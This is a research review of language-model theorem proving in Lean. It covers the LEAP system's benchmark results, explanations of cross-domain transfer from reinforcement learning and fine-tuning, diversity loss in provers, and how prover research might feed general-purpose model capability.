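LEAP uses Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout, with no specialised prover, and works on a theorem as follows:

1. The model writes an argument in words, translates it into Lean and revises it using the error messages.
2. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas that would together imply the theorem, and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that assumes them. Lean checks that the theorem really does follow.
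3. The model then reviews the plan and rejects it if the lemmas are no easier than the theorem.
4. LEAP repeats the process on each lemma and stores every lemma it proves, so that other parts of the search can reuse it.

The third step, the review, catches circular plans that Lean accepts. In one run without it, the model proposed a "lemma" identical to a theorem it was already trying to prove. Lean accepted the plan because a theorem follows from itself, and the search looped. On one hard Putnam problem, LEAP failed in all eight runs without the review but succeeded within two runs with it.

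The table gives the number of Lean-IMO-Bench problems that each system solved, out of 30 in each half.

| System | Specialised prover? | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | yes | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | no | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt and up to 20 revisions | no | 11 | – |
| Hilbert (Gemini 3.1 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2) | yes | 11 | 2 |
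| Aristotle | yes | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Opus 4.5 | no | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP without stored lemmas | no | 22 | 12 |
| LEAP | no | 25 | 17 |

Error messages alone nearly doubled Gemini's score on the basic problems, even though it wrote far fewer drafts. Breaking the theorem into lemmas doubled the score again. LEAP's remaining failures were in geometry, where it solved 2 of 14 problems, and advanced combinatorics, where it solved 2 of 8. It solved every problem in algebra and number theory.

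LEAP solved 25 and 17 problems, or 83.3% and 56.7%, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's informal scores. LEAP used a newer model and far more computation than one informal attempt, so these results don't show that the model now reasons better in Lean than in words. They do show that most of the gap on these problems came from having to write a long proof without checking it along the way.

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved three basic problems in 128 separate attempts and two with up to 20 revisions. Kung and colleagues conclude from this that it didn't benefit from error messages. But the revision result comes from at most 21 drafts, so it could reflect some benefit. VERINA is better evidence on this point, and revision helped provers there too.

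### Which way does the skill flow?

The ranking of systems at formal proof has changed quickly. In a PutnamBench ranking that Breen and colleagues reproduce, Hilbert is first with 462 of 660 problems solved, and Seed-Prover, a specialised prover, is second with 329. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own solved three. Kung and colleagues now call PutnamBench saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems, and use the 2025 Putnam instead. On that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 each solved no problems in 128 attempts, while Hilbert solved four, Aristotle nine, and LEAP all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent and the company Axiom also have self-reported scores of 12.

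Twelve problems are too few to rank the leading systems, and the developers themselves reported all three perfect scores. But LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent had no training specifically for proof, so a specialised prover is no longer necessary for top results. Hilbert uses the same general-purpose model as LEAP and adds Goedel-Prover-V2, yet it did much worse on both halves of Lean-IMO-Bench. The way a system organizes the work therefore matters more than whether it includes that prover. A prover might still improve LEAP if it handled the small lemmas, but Kung and colleagues did not test this.

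LEAP also proved all nine of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AlphaProof Nexus, a system with specialised components, had solved. This comparison favors LEAP less than it seems to, because it leaves out the problems that AlphaProof Nexus tried and failed to solve.

Experiments within a single system also suggest that informal skill helps with formal proof. *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had three general-purpose models prove 21 Lean theorems, mostly at undergraduate level. The strict pass rate roughly doubled when the models first wrote a proof in ordinary language. Informal proofs did not give Gemini a similar gain on Lean-IMO-Bench, probably because those Lean proofs are much longer and it had no chance to fix them. *MathCoPilot*'s sample is small, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also did better when it reasoned in words before writing Lean.

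General-purpose and specialised models fail in different ways when translating problems into Lean. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about buying at least 550 donuts, sold by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen. A version of Claude understood the problem but called a Lean function that doesn't exist. A specialised translator wrote more plausible Lean but charged $7.49 for each donut. The researchers started with a model that already reasoned well in words, taught it Lean with about 183,000 translated problems and 5,800 worked examples, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The resulting model translated problems better than both general-purpose and specialised models. They didn't try starting with a model that knew Lean and then teaching it to reason.

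Kung and colleagues cite two other benchmarks, FormalProofBench and TaoBench, on which general-purpose models often do worse than specialised provers. This fits the results without tools on small programs, physics and algebra. Training on Lean is a clear advantage when a model has to write a whole proof in one go and can't look anything up. General skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and following error messages, matter more when the model can look up definitions and fix its errors, and those skills may come from training on software as much as from mathematics.

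LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent added no training on proofs, but the general-purpose models they use, Gemini and Claude, may already have been trained on Lean. Google and Anthropic publish too little for outsiders to check. If the models were trained on Lean, some of the formal skill in these results came from that training, and informal reasoning carries over to formal proof less than the scores suggest.

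## Why does training on one kind of problem change performance on another?

Researchers have offered four explanations, and each fits some of the results. Reinforcement learning may change how often a model uses the strategies it already has. It may spare other skills because it changes the model less than imitation does. It may give the model abilities it lacked. Much of the gain may also come from habits such as formatting answers correctly, reasoning for longer and finishing within the length limit. More than one explanation can be true, but they lead to different expectations about training on Lean proofs.

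### Choosing among strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues give the most precise account, which treats answering a problem as two steps. The model picks a strategy from a fixed list, such as checking every case or deriving a formula, and then carries it out. Math training makes the model more likely to pick some strategies. This change carries over more to a new problem when the model represents that problem more like the training problems. A number called the overlap measures this similarity.

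For each strategy, the theory adds up the overlaps of the training problems that the strategy can solve. Suppose three training problems have overlaps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with a new problem. Strategies A and B can solve all three, so each scores 1.0, while strategy C can solve only the first and scores 0.6. If training goes on long enough, only the strategies with the top score survive, in their original proportions. The chance of picking a strategy that works on the new problem is then

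$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favored by training and valid for the new task})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favored by training})}$$

If the model originally picked A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the favored strategies, A and B, had a total probability of 0.8. The table shows the effect on different tasks. Its last column applies the theory's result for SFT to a teacher that always uses B.

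| What the new task accepts | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating a teacher that always uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 1 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning helps when the task needs A, because the model no longer tries C instead. It hurts when the task accepts B or C, because training shifts most of C's share to A, which doesn't work on that task. When only C works, the starting model would have about a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts, while the trained model would never solve it.

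Imitation (SFT) can raise or lower performance more than reinforcement learning, because it favors only the strategies the teacher demonstrated rather than every strategy that earns the reward. That would explain why SFT hurt performance so much outside mathematics and yet raised Qwen's GPQA score more than reinforcement learning did.

Real training stops well before this limit. In the theory, after a run of any length, a strategy's weight on the new problem is multiplied by its growth factor on each training problem, raised to the power of that problem's overlap with the new one. If training triples a strategy's probability on a problem with overlap 0.5, its weight on the new problem grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. So C would become rarer long before it disappeared.

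The theory depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a fixed list of strategies that training can't add to. It also assumes that the training problems don't overlap, which is hard to believe of 48,000 math problems, although the researchers say the analysis extends to a weaker condition. To turn strategy choices into scores, they also assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem. If math practice made a model more careful in long calculations, and that care carried over to code, the theory wouldn't account for the improvement.

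Nobody can identify the strategies in a real network or how they overlap, so the theory can be made to fit almost any pattern of gains and losses after the fact. It explains how Qwen's and Gemma's performance could change in opposite directions after the same training, but nobody could have used it to predict which model would improve at tool use.

### Fewer routes to an answer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues checked one part of the theory by comparing what the models write. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 math, science and coding questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, and another 16 from the version trained only on math. GPT-5.6-Luna described the strategy behind each answer, then grouped the answers by strategy without seeing which model wrote them. A stronger model checked the results.

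After math training, the average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). It fell most on the coding tests, although the training data contained no code. One coding question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. Eight of the starting model's answers kept a sorted list and used binary search, six compared the numbers pair by pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 answers used binary search.

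In 487 (12.7%) of its 3,840 answers, the trained model also used a strategy that was missing from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Training may not have created these strategies, since a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time. Two batches of answers from the starting model would also differ to some extent, but the researchers don't report that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 12.7% is sampling noise.

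The drop in the number of strategies is better evidence that math practice changes how a model approaches code. It doesn't show that this change caused the higher coding scores, since the model may also have become better at carrying out the strategies it kept.

### How far training moves a model

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues tested this on their own Qwen models. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers as it processes a prompt. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce these lists to two dimensions, averaged the results, and measured how far training moved the averages.

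| Model | Shift on math | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on low-reasoning tests | Average score on low-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| After SFT (thinking) | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| After SFT (no thinking) | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

Huan and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning moved the model least on all three groups of tests. But on the low-reasoning tests, where SFT did the most harm, the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much performance fell. Reinforcement learning and SFT with thinking moved the model almost equally far, but reinforcement learning raised the average score while SFT with thinking more than halved it. SFT without thinking moved the model three times as far as SFT with thinking and lowered scores less. The finished Qwen3-14B with thinking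 off had moved further still, by 129.8, and scored far above the starting model on three of the four tests.

The direction of the change must therefore matter as well as its size. The same team's analysis of which words had become much more probable than in the starting model gives a hint about direction. In the reinforcement-learning model, these were mostly words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So", while the SFT model's list included many words irrelevant to the problem.

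The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why reinforcement learning would change a model less than SFT, using the two directions of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. SFT takes its examples from the target distribution, in this case the teacher's solutions, and penalizes the model for giving any of them a low probability. If the teacher uses a method that the model would choose 1% of the time, the penalty is large, and training pushes the model towards that method even if its usual one works. Reinforcement learning takes its examples from the model itself, so a model that already has one good method can keep using it without learning the teacher's.

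*RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) is also about why models forget less under online reinforcement learning, which trains them on their current attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite it for the idea that this training preserves a model's original preferences among the strategies that survive.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) separates the effect of the training data from that of the algorithm. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, protected earlier skills just as well, so GRPO's particular way of scoring attempts isn't what prevents forgetting. The paper also tested imitation of text the model had written itself. Forgetting was severe when all the text came from the model before training, and milder when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Imitating text generated during a reinforcement learning run also reduced forgetting.

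Those examples were already in the model's own style, yet training on them caused severe forgetting, so another model's style can't be the whole reason that SFT does harm. Part of the reason is probably that SFT keeps pushing the model towards the same fixed texts for as long as it runs, whereas GRPO stops updating on a problem once the model solves it in every attempt. The results also support Huan and colleagues' later emphasis on training with the model's own text.

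### New ability or better odds?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training with checkable rewards only draws out what a model can already do. They compared trained models with their starting models on math, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of their own runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

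They also checked whether the gap arose simply because the trained model was less random. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's helped a little but didn't close the gap. By contrast, a 7B model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts.

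By contrast, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *ProRL*, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and Huang's team got mixed results from its own shorter, math-only runs.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
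| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024, Gemma | 24.4 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| BoxNet puzzles, Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet puzzles, Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The AIME results are weak evidence for either side, because Qwen's changes in Pass@1024 come from two problems lost in one year and two gained in the other. Three of those four changes depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024.

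Lucky guesses can also distort the comparison. A model that guessed at random among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A starting model whose wrong answers vary will sometimes guess correctly, while a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer will not. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that both kinds of model had produced at least one sound solution to most of them, but they checked only a handful of AIME problems. The starting models also caught up on coding problems, and this result is more convincing because random guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test.

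BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets, gives the strongest evidence that training can produce a new ability. On one puzzle, Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its true success rate therefore rose from almost certainly below 0.3% to about 73%.

Under Cheng, Huang and colleagues' theory, this can happen without any new strategy. Suppose a valid strategy starts with a probability of 0.001 and all the favored strategies together have 0.01. Training raises the valid strategy's probability to 0.1, and the chance of solving the problem within 16 attempts from 1.6% to 81%. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in this sense everything a trained model writes was "already there". Whether the result counts as a new ability is then mostly a matter of definition, though for a user who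 gets one answer per question, a rise from 0.3% to 73% is a new ability.

Transfer depends on how often the starting model succeeds. If training mainly makes the model more likely to do things it already does sometimes, transfer should be strongest in subjects that pretraining covered well. Cheng, Hao and colleagues' comparison of six subjects fits this explanation.

### Format, length and persistence

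Yue and colleagues found that base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers when they had no examples to copy, although with enough attempts they also produced well-formed ones. Learning the format would therefore raise Pass@1 a lot and Pass@1024 very little, and a change in strategy preferences predicts the same pattern. Their main math models earned rewards only for correct answers, but this still rewarded format indirectly, because a correct answer earned nothing if the checker couldn't find it.

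The clearest control would reward a model at random, or for something irrelevant such as length, and see how much of the transfer remained. The closest transfer experiment described so far is Wang, Wang and colleagues' work on synthetic logic, where a reward that ignored correctness did not reproduce the gains. Nobody reports such a run for the main math-only experiments. In Meta's software experiment, most of the apparent gain in math disappeared under lenient marking, which is more direct evidence of the format effect.

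Training may also help in other subjects because the model learns to reason for longer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues mention that each training step took more computing time as the run went on, because the model's answers grew longer. A model that keeps working on a problem has a better chance of solving it in any subject.

Habits can also lower scores. In one ToolUse question, the task is to get five facts about axolotls. Before math training, Qwen made one correct tool call. Afterwards it made the same call, requested the tool's output, invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the scorer marked it wrong. The model still chose the right tool, but it no longer stopped after the first call.

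Habits don't explain every loss. In another run, Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's math training. Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but Pass@1024 fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. The trained model failed all 1,024 attempts, and every program it wrote ran out of time. This looks like the loss of strategy C in the table above, even though the model had just practised this kind of problem.

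### What this implies for Lean

Without a direct experiment on a general-purpose model, the following predictions about Lean are inferences.

If the strategy theory is right, formal training should transfer unevenly. Suppose a model solves one type of geometry problem using a pictorial argument 50% of the time, coordinates 30% and trigonometry 20%. Ordinary math training rewards correct answers from all three methods, so it leaves the proportions alone. In Lean, coordinates may be the only approach the model can turn into a valid proof, because they reduce the problem to algebra that automatic tactics can handle. Training in Lean would then make coordinates the model's usual method. It would do better on new problems that suit coordinates and worse on those that need a pictorial argument, even if both are in ordinary language.

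This assumes that the model treats a Lean theorem and a word problem as similar. Under the theory, if their overlap were zero, training on one would not change strategy choices on the other. A prover that writes only Lean code may be close to this case and show little transfer or forgetting. A prover that reasons in words first has more overlap, so both transfer and forgetting can be greater.

The experiments on forgetting suggest that the imitation stage is the riskier part of prover training, because most of the proofs the model imitates come from outside it or from earlier versions of it. The format explanation suggests that part of the apparent advantage of ordinary math training would disappear if marking were lenient about format, since provers don't practice putting final answers in a box.

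### Narrowing in provers

Provers show the same loss of variety within Lean. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F. The prover solved 38 with 16 attempts per theorem, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. Starting the proofs with different tactics, using a fixed schedule of 15 openings (one of them empty) and some short hints, raised these totals to 55, 58 and 60. Rewording the instructions instead had no net effect, and adding meaningless comments cut the 16-attempt total from 38 to 25.

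The prover's own openings were repetitive. For 120 of the 244 theorems, it began every attempt at a given theorem with the same tactic, and three tactics accounted for 65% of all its openings. The count of 120 is somewhat inflated because the search stopped once it found a proof. The total of 13,159 attempts implies that the 42 solved theorems averaged only five or six attempts each. But even if all 42 are among the 120, the prover still opened all 64 attempts the same way on 78 of the 202 unsolved theorems.

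Burton attributes both the prover's ability and its narrowness to reinforcement learning, because the pretrained version of the same model proved nothing. But that comparison leaves out the supervised fine-tuning on Lean proofs that came between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. When He and colleagues tested the fine-tuned version, it solved 47.1% of miniF2F within 32 attempts, against 49.2% after reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning produced nearly all of the ability. Fine-tuning may also have produced much of the narrowness, because going from 32 to 128 attempts added about 2 points for both versions.

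The same prover that solved 49.2% of this test solved only 17.2% within 32 attempts in Burton's set-up, probably because something in the prompts or the processing of the output lost valid proofs. If so, the fixed openings may have partly corrected that fault as well as adding variety. Other provers routinely solved 15 of the 17 theorems in the net gain at 16 attempts. The improvement appeared again in three repeated runs, averaging 12 theorems, but the flat result between 32 and 64 attempts comes from a single run.

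The decline at large budgets in He and colleagues' GRPO run is better evidence that reinforcement learning itself narrows a prover, because it comes from comparing one model before and after training. They also explain why rare successes matter at those budgets. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. For a theorem the model proves in half its attempts, Pass@1 rises by 10 points and Pass@512 stays at 100%. For a theorem it proves on average once in 512 attempts, Pass@1 hardly moves, but Pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Gains at a budget of N attempts come mostly from theorems with a success rate near 1/N, and GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest proofs.

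Their remedy reduces the reward for proofs that the model already finds probable. With 32 attempts per theorem, the reward for a valid proof is

$$r = 1 - 0.25 \times \frac{32 - \text{rank}}{32}$$

where rank 1 is the most probable attempt and rank 32 the least. The most probable attempt earns about 0.76 if it is valid, the least probable earns 1, and an invalid proof still earns 0. Taking several update steps on each batch also helped, because once the common proofs reach GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move them, the later steps act on the rare ones. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the decline at large budgets but brought little improvement on its own.

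During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the unchanged prover solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the modified version with two update steps solved 8,065. In a larger run, the modified method, which keeps rare proofs in use, raised the score on held-out theorems of the same kind from 83.1% to 88.8% at 128 attempts, but raised the score on miniF2F, a set of contest problems, only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

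Cheng, Huang and colleagues' formula implies that a reward that kept strategy C in use would also protect tasks outside Lean that need C. The tests by He and colleagues covered only theorem proving, so it is unknown whether their reward reduces forgetting on other tasks.

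## By what routes could prover research raise general capability?

Capability spillover is a rise in general AI capability caused by research aimed at something narrower. A prover project could cause it even if the prover works only on mathematics, because the project may also publish a training algorithm, a collection of theorems, software for running Lean at scale or a way of labelling reasoning steps. Developers of general-purpose models can adopt any of these.

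There is little direct evidence that training a model to write formal proofs improves the same model's other abilities. Math training usually raises coding scores and sometimes science scores in small open models, but nobody has shown the same for Lean training. No developer seems to have built a general-purpose model out of a finished prover, either.

### GRPO, a method that spread

The clearest case of spillover from mathematics is GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Ma and colleagues used it for questions in subjects from chemistry to the humanities, and Meta's team used it for fixing software bugs.

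Developers have also adopted GRPO for much larger general-purpose models. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, used a modified GRPO to train a 560-billion-parameter model on science and mathematics, code, and tool use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on 21 kinds of task at once, including safety, chat and reading long documents. Each training step used 256 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

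It is harder to say how much general AI would have lost without *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO. Meituan modified GRPO by dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model, changing how answers of different lengths count, and setting separate limits on how far one batch can push good and bad attempts. It mainly kept the comparison of each attempt with others at the same problem. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has its own algorithm, CISPO. Without GRPO, developers would probably have settled on something similar, perhaps somewhat later.

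*DeepSeekMath* also used ordinary math problems, not formal proofs, for reinforcement learning. No method that began in formal proof appears to have spread in the same way. One that could is the reward He and colleagues designed to favor rare correct proofs, since nothing in it is specific to Lean. Another is Kim and Yun's use of error reports to mark separate steps. Neither Meituan nor NVIDIA describes using either method.

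Methods currently seem to move mostly from general AI development to provers. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on automatic formalization, describes how Mistral built its prover Leanstral 1.5. Mistral trained its existing model Mistral Small 4 on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean, then fine-tuned it on a mixture in which half the tokens came from records of agents writing Lean code. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning inside its own agent software, Mistral Vibe, using MiniMax's CISPO algorithm to reward proofs that Lean accepted, excluding any that relied on `sorry` or on extra axioms (statements assumed without proof). Leanstral's starting model, reinforcement learning algorithm and agent software therefore all came from outside formal proof.

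### Lean inside general-purpose models

Developers can also put Lean problems into the training of a general-purpose model. Meituan did this in four steps:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters translated competition problems and their answers into Lean statements. Lean rejected those with syntax errors, and a language model rejected those whose meaning had changed.
2. Existing theorem-proving tools solved some of the statements. For each proof, a model then wrote a line of reasoning that could have led to it.
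3. Meituan fine-tuned its own base model on the statements, reasoning and proofs, which produced a prover.
4. Meituan enlarged the data with the prover's own successes in repeated rounds, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In each round it also added written reasoning to the new proofs and retrained the prover from scratch.

Meituan then included the proofs in the supervised fine-tuning data for its general-purpose model, together with math, science, code, logic and agent tasks. This is a documented case of prover research contributing to a general-purpose model, since Meituan used existing proving tools and modelled its Lean server on the one built for Kimina-Prover. But Meituan did not use Lean in the main reinforcement learning stage, a large one that took nearly 20% as much computation as pretraining.

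Meituan compared the finished model with six others from 2025. In the table, the miniF2F columns measure Lean proving and the other columns measure general skills. Some of the general scores, including most SWE-bench scores, come from other developers' reports.

| Model | miniF2F, Pass@1 | miniF2F, Pass@32 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 67.6 | 81.6 | 90.6 | 81.5 | 79.4 | 59.4 |
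| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.6 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.4 | 51.2 | 94.6 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 88.9 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9 | 41.8 | 89.2 | 84.0 | 74.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.9 | 26.6 | 92.5 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 34.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 10.9 | 27.0 | 85.5 | 78.3 | 61.1 | 64.2 |

The model clearly learned Lean from the Lean data. With 32 attempts, it scored within a percentage point of the 82.4% that DeepSeek reported for its largest specialised prover. DeepSeek-V3.1's lead over the other five models suggests that DeepSeek, which also builds provers, trained its general-purpose model on Lean data too.

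The general scores show no such advantage. LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two models that are good at Lean, average within 3 points of the other five on each of the four general tests. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5 solved less than a third as many miniF2F problems as LongCat, but it scored higher on all four general tests. The seven models differ in so many ways that comparing them couldn't reveal a small benefit, but a large one would probably show.

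Unlike Meituan, NVIDIA also used Lean in reinforcement learning. Its supervised data included formal proofs reused from a smaller model, and it added a new environment for checking formal proofs. An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* training guide shows that the Lean checker runs in the same software container as the Python tools, so once the software exists, adding Lean to a general training run is fairly easy. Lean was one of 21 environments. That count doesn't give Lean's share of the problems, but anyone can work it out from the reinforcement learning data, which NVIDIA has released.

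Neither company reports training the same model with and without the Lean data, which would be the obvious test. Meituan did run a similar test for ordinary reasoning data. It increased the proportion of math, science and coding problems in a late stage of pretraining a small model of the same design, and single-attempt scores rose by 27.7% on AIME 2024 and 6.5% on LiveCodeBench. Meituan says its formal and agent data were also meant to improve reasoning, but it gives no comparable figures for them.

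Outsiders could run the test on NVIDIA's model, but it would be expensive. By default, each of the three stages that use checkable rewards needs 183 GPU nodes, or about 1,500 GPUs if each node has the usual eight, though the guide also offers smaller configurations. NVIDIA's list of released models includes the base and finished models but not the fine-tuned version that reinforcement learning started from, so outsiders would have to recreate it first.

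### Mixing subjects in one run

NVIDIA found that training on all environments together gave stable gains, whereas training on a single one caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. It gives no figures and doesn't name the environments. Still, the result suggests that the gains from math-only training in small base models may not appear in a large model that already has many skills. Such a model has more abilities that training could damage, as the instruction-tuned models in the math-only experiments did.

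Meituan found almost the reverse. When it mixed subjects, training on one hurt performance on another, an effect called negative transfer. Meituan attributes this to answer lengths that differed between subjects, which made successive batches too dissimilar. It therefore trained separate copies of the model on science and mathematics, on code, and on tool use, merged their parameters, and finished with a round of general training.

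The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict, because their training systems differ in many details. Meituan's system used attempts from several older versions of the model, which makes training less stable, while NVIDIA's used attempts from versions at most one update behind. Both results mean that the effect of adding Lean proofs depends on what else is in the mixture and how the developer combines the parts. Training a model on Lean alone would measure transfer and forgetting, but not how much a Lean environment adds to a mixture of 21.

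### Labels from a checker

A proof checker can also supply labels for training other models. *LeanPRM* used Lean's verdicts to train a small model to grade informal proofs. No developer appears to have reported using a grader trained this way to train a general-purpose model.

Developers have less need of one for questions with known answers. Meituan trained a language model to compare each response with the reference answer. On a human-labeled test set, it was right 98.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 94.0% when it didn't, compared with 80.9% for a rule-based checker.

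Proofs have no reference answer, so NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* team left them out of its training data. That excludes a large part of mathematics, including most of what research mathematicians do. If Lean, or a checker trained on Lean's labels, could score proofs reliably, developers could train on problems they now discard. This seems the most plausible way for formal proof to add something that ordinary math training can't, although nobody has shown that the gain would extend beyond mathematics.

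### Szegedy's argument

In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, made an early case that formal mathematics could lead to general AI. He argued that autoformalization was a promising path for systems to learn sophisticated, general-purpose reasoning across mathematics and computer science. Autoformalization means automatically turning mathematics written in ordinary language into statements and proofs that a computer can check. The 2019 draft made a stronger claim but hedged it, saying that autoformalization "might be still the most promising path".

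The slides for his talk *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020) outline a system that learns to translate mathematics into formal language and to prove theorems at the same time. It connects a language model, a formal reasoning agent and a proof assistant to collections of informal and formal mathematics. Such a system could learn from ordinary mathematical writing with very little human labelling. Translating requires understanding the text, proving requires reasoning about it, and the proof assistant rejects invalid proofs with very little computation. If this worked, each theorem the system proved would become new training material.

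Szegedy predicted that automated systems would rival humans in general reasoning in the coming years, with autoformalization as "the fastest path", according to a master's student who quotes him in *Agda and machine learning* (2020), a mailing-list thread. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a post in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, takes issue with a related forecast that autoformalization could produce a "human level" mathematical reasoner within a decade. The post questions whether there is only one human level, since mathematicians differ so much in what they can do.

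Later developments fit only part of Szegedy's argument. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2022), which Szegedy co-wrote, reported that language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems into a formal language. The models had this ability from general training on text, so general capability came first and helped autoformalization, the reverse of the order Szegedy had proposed. Later, RLVR provided automatic feedback from answer keys and software tests, which don't require formalization. Szegedy was right that automatic checking would become central to training reasoning models, but the checker didn't have to be a proof assistant.

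The loop may still matter later. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe "amazing progress" in autoformalization during 2025 and name four companies working on it: Math Inc, Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom. But they also note that people still checked or corrected the translations and worked out the proofs in detail by hand. A system that needs this much human work can't generate its own training material at the scale Szegedy had in mind.

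### What the largest developers say

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, said the company reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computation at answer time. DeepMind had reached silver-medal level in 2024 with a geometry system and AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2025 it used a version of its general-purpose model Gemini instead.

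DeepMind described a less purely general approach than OpenAI did. It said it had trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. The company didn't say whether any of the data was formal.

These statements suggest that progress in general training now drives progress in mathematics more than the reverse. But both companies had a commercial reason to present the results as general, and neither published enough for outsiders to check. The statements also leave open whether training on mathematics made the models better at anything else.

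### Is theorem proving contained?

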